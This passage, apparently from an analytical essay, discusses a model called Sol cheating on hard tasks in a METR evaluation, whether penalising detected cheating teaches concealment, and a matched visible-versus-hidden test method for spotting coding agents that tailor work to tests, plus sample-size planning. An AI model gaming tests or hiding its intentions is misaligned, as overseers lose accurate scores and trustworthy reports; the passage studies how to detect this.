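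Sol's behavior is what we would expect if its reward could be exploited, but it is weak evidence that such a reward caused the behavior. Outsiders don't know what rewards OpenAI used, and METR believes that the wording of instructions and prompts also affects how often models cheat. A model could seek a high score because the prompt mentions scoring.

The reward analysis is less informative when developers penalize the cheating they detect. A model that stops cheating and one that hides it better earn the same reward, so the objective does not determine which one training will produce. METR saw Sol's obvious misbehavior as a somewhat reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect worse problems, and said it might become more concerned about a future model that showed much less of it. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could teach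 a model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A company can test whether a coding agent tailors its work to the acceptance tests by giving it the same tasks twice, once with those tests visible and once with them hidden. The company then grades both sets of work with additional tests that the agent never sees. If the agent passes the visible tests far more often than the additional ones, it is probably tailoring some of its work to the tests it can see.

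### Secret training and predictions without a size

A public collection such as C4 can stand in for undisclosed training text when the differences in frequency are large, but undisclosed rewards have no such substitute. A deployer can guess that a coding model earned rewards for passing tests, but can't know how carefully the developer blocked exploits. Model updates can also break previously stable behavior, as Vinay notes, so a matched pair has to be run again after each update.

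Before METR's test, we could have predicted from the reward that Sol would cheat on some hard tasks, but not that the cheating would change its estimated time horizon by a factor of 24. For the archive, an error rate of 0.6% on rare spellings would confirm the prediction as well as a rate of 6%, but it would be too low to justify any checking.

Not knowing the size of the drop in accuracy also makes it hard to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 99% to 90% at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 100 cases of each kind. For a drop from 99% to 98%, the tester needs about 2,300 of each kind. As models improve, more of the remaining drops will be this small, and a deployer will have to decide whether one would matter before testing for it.
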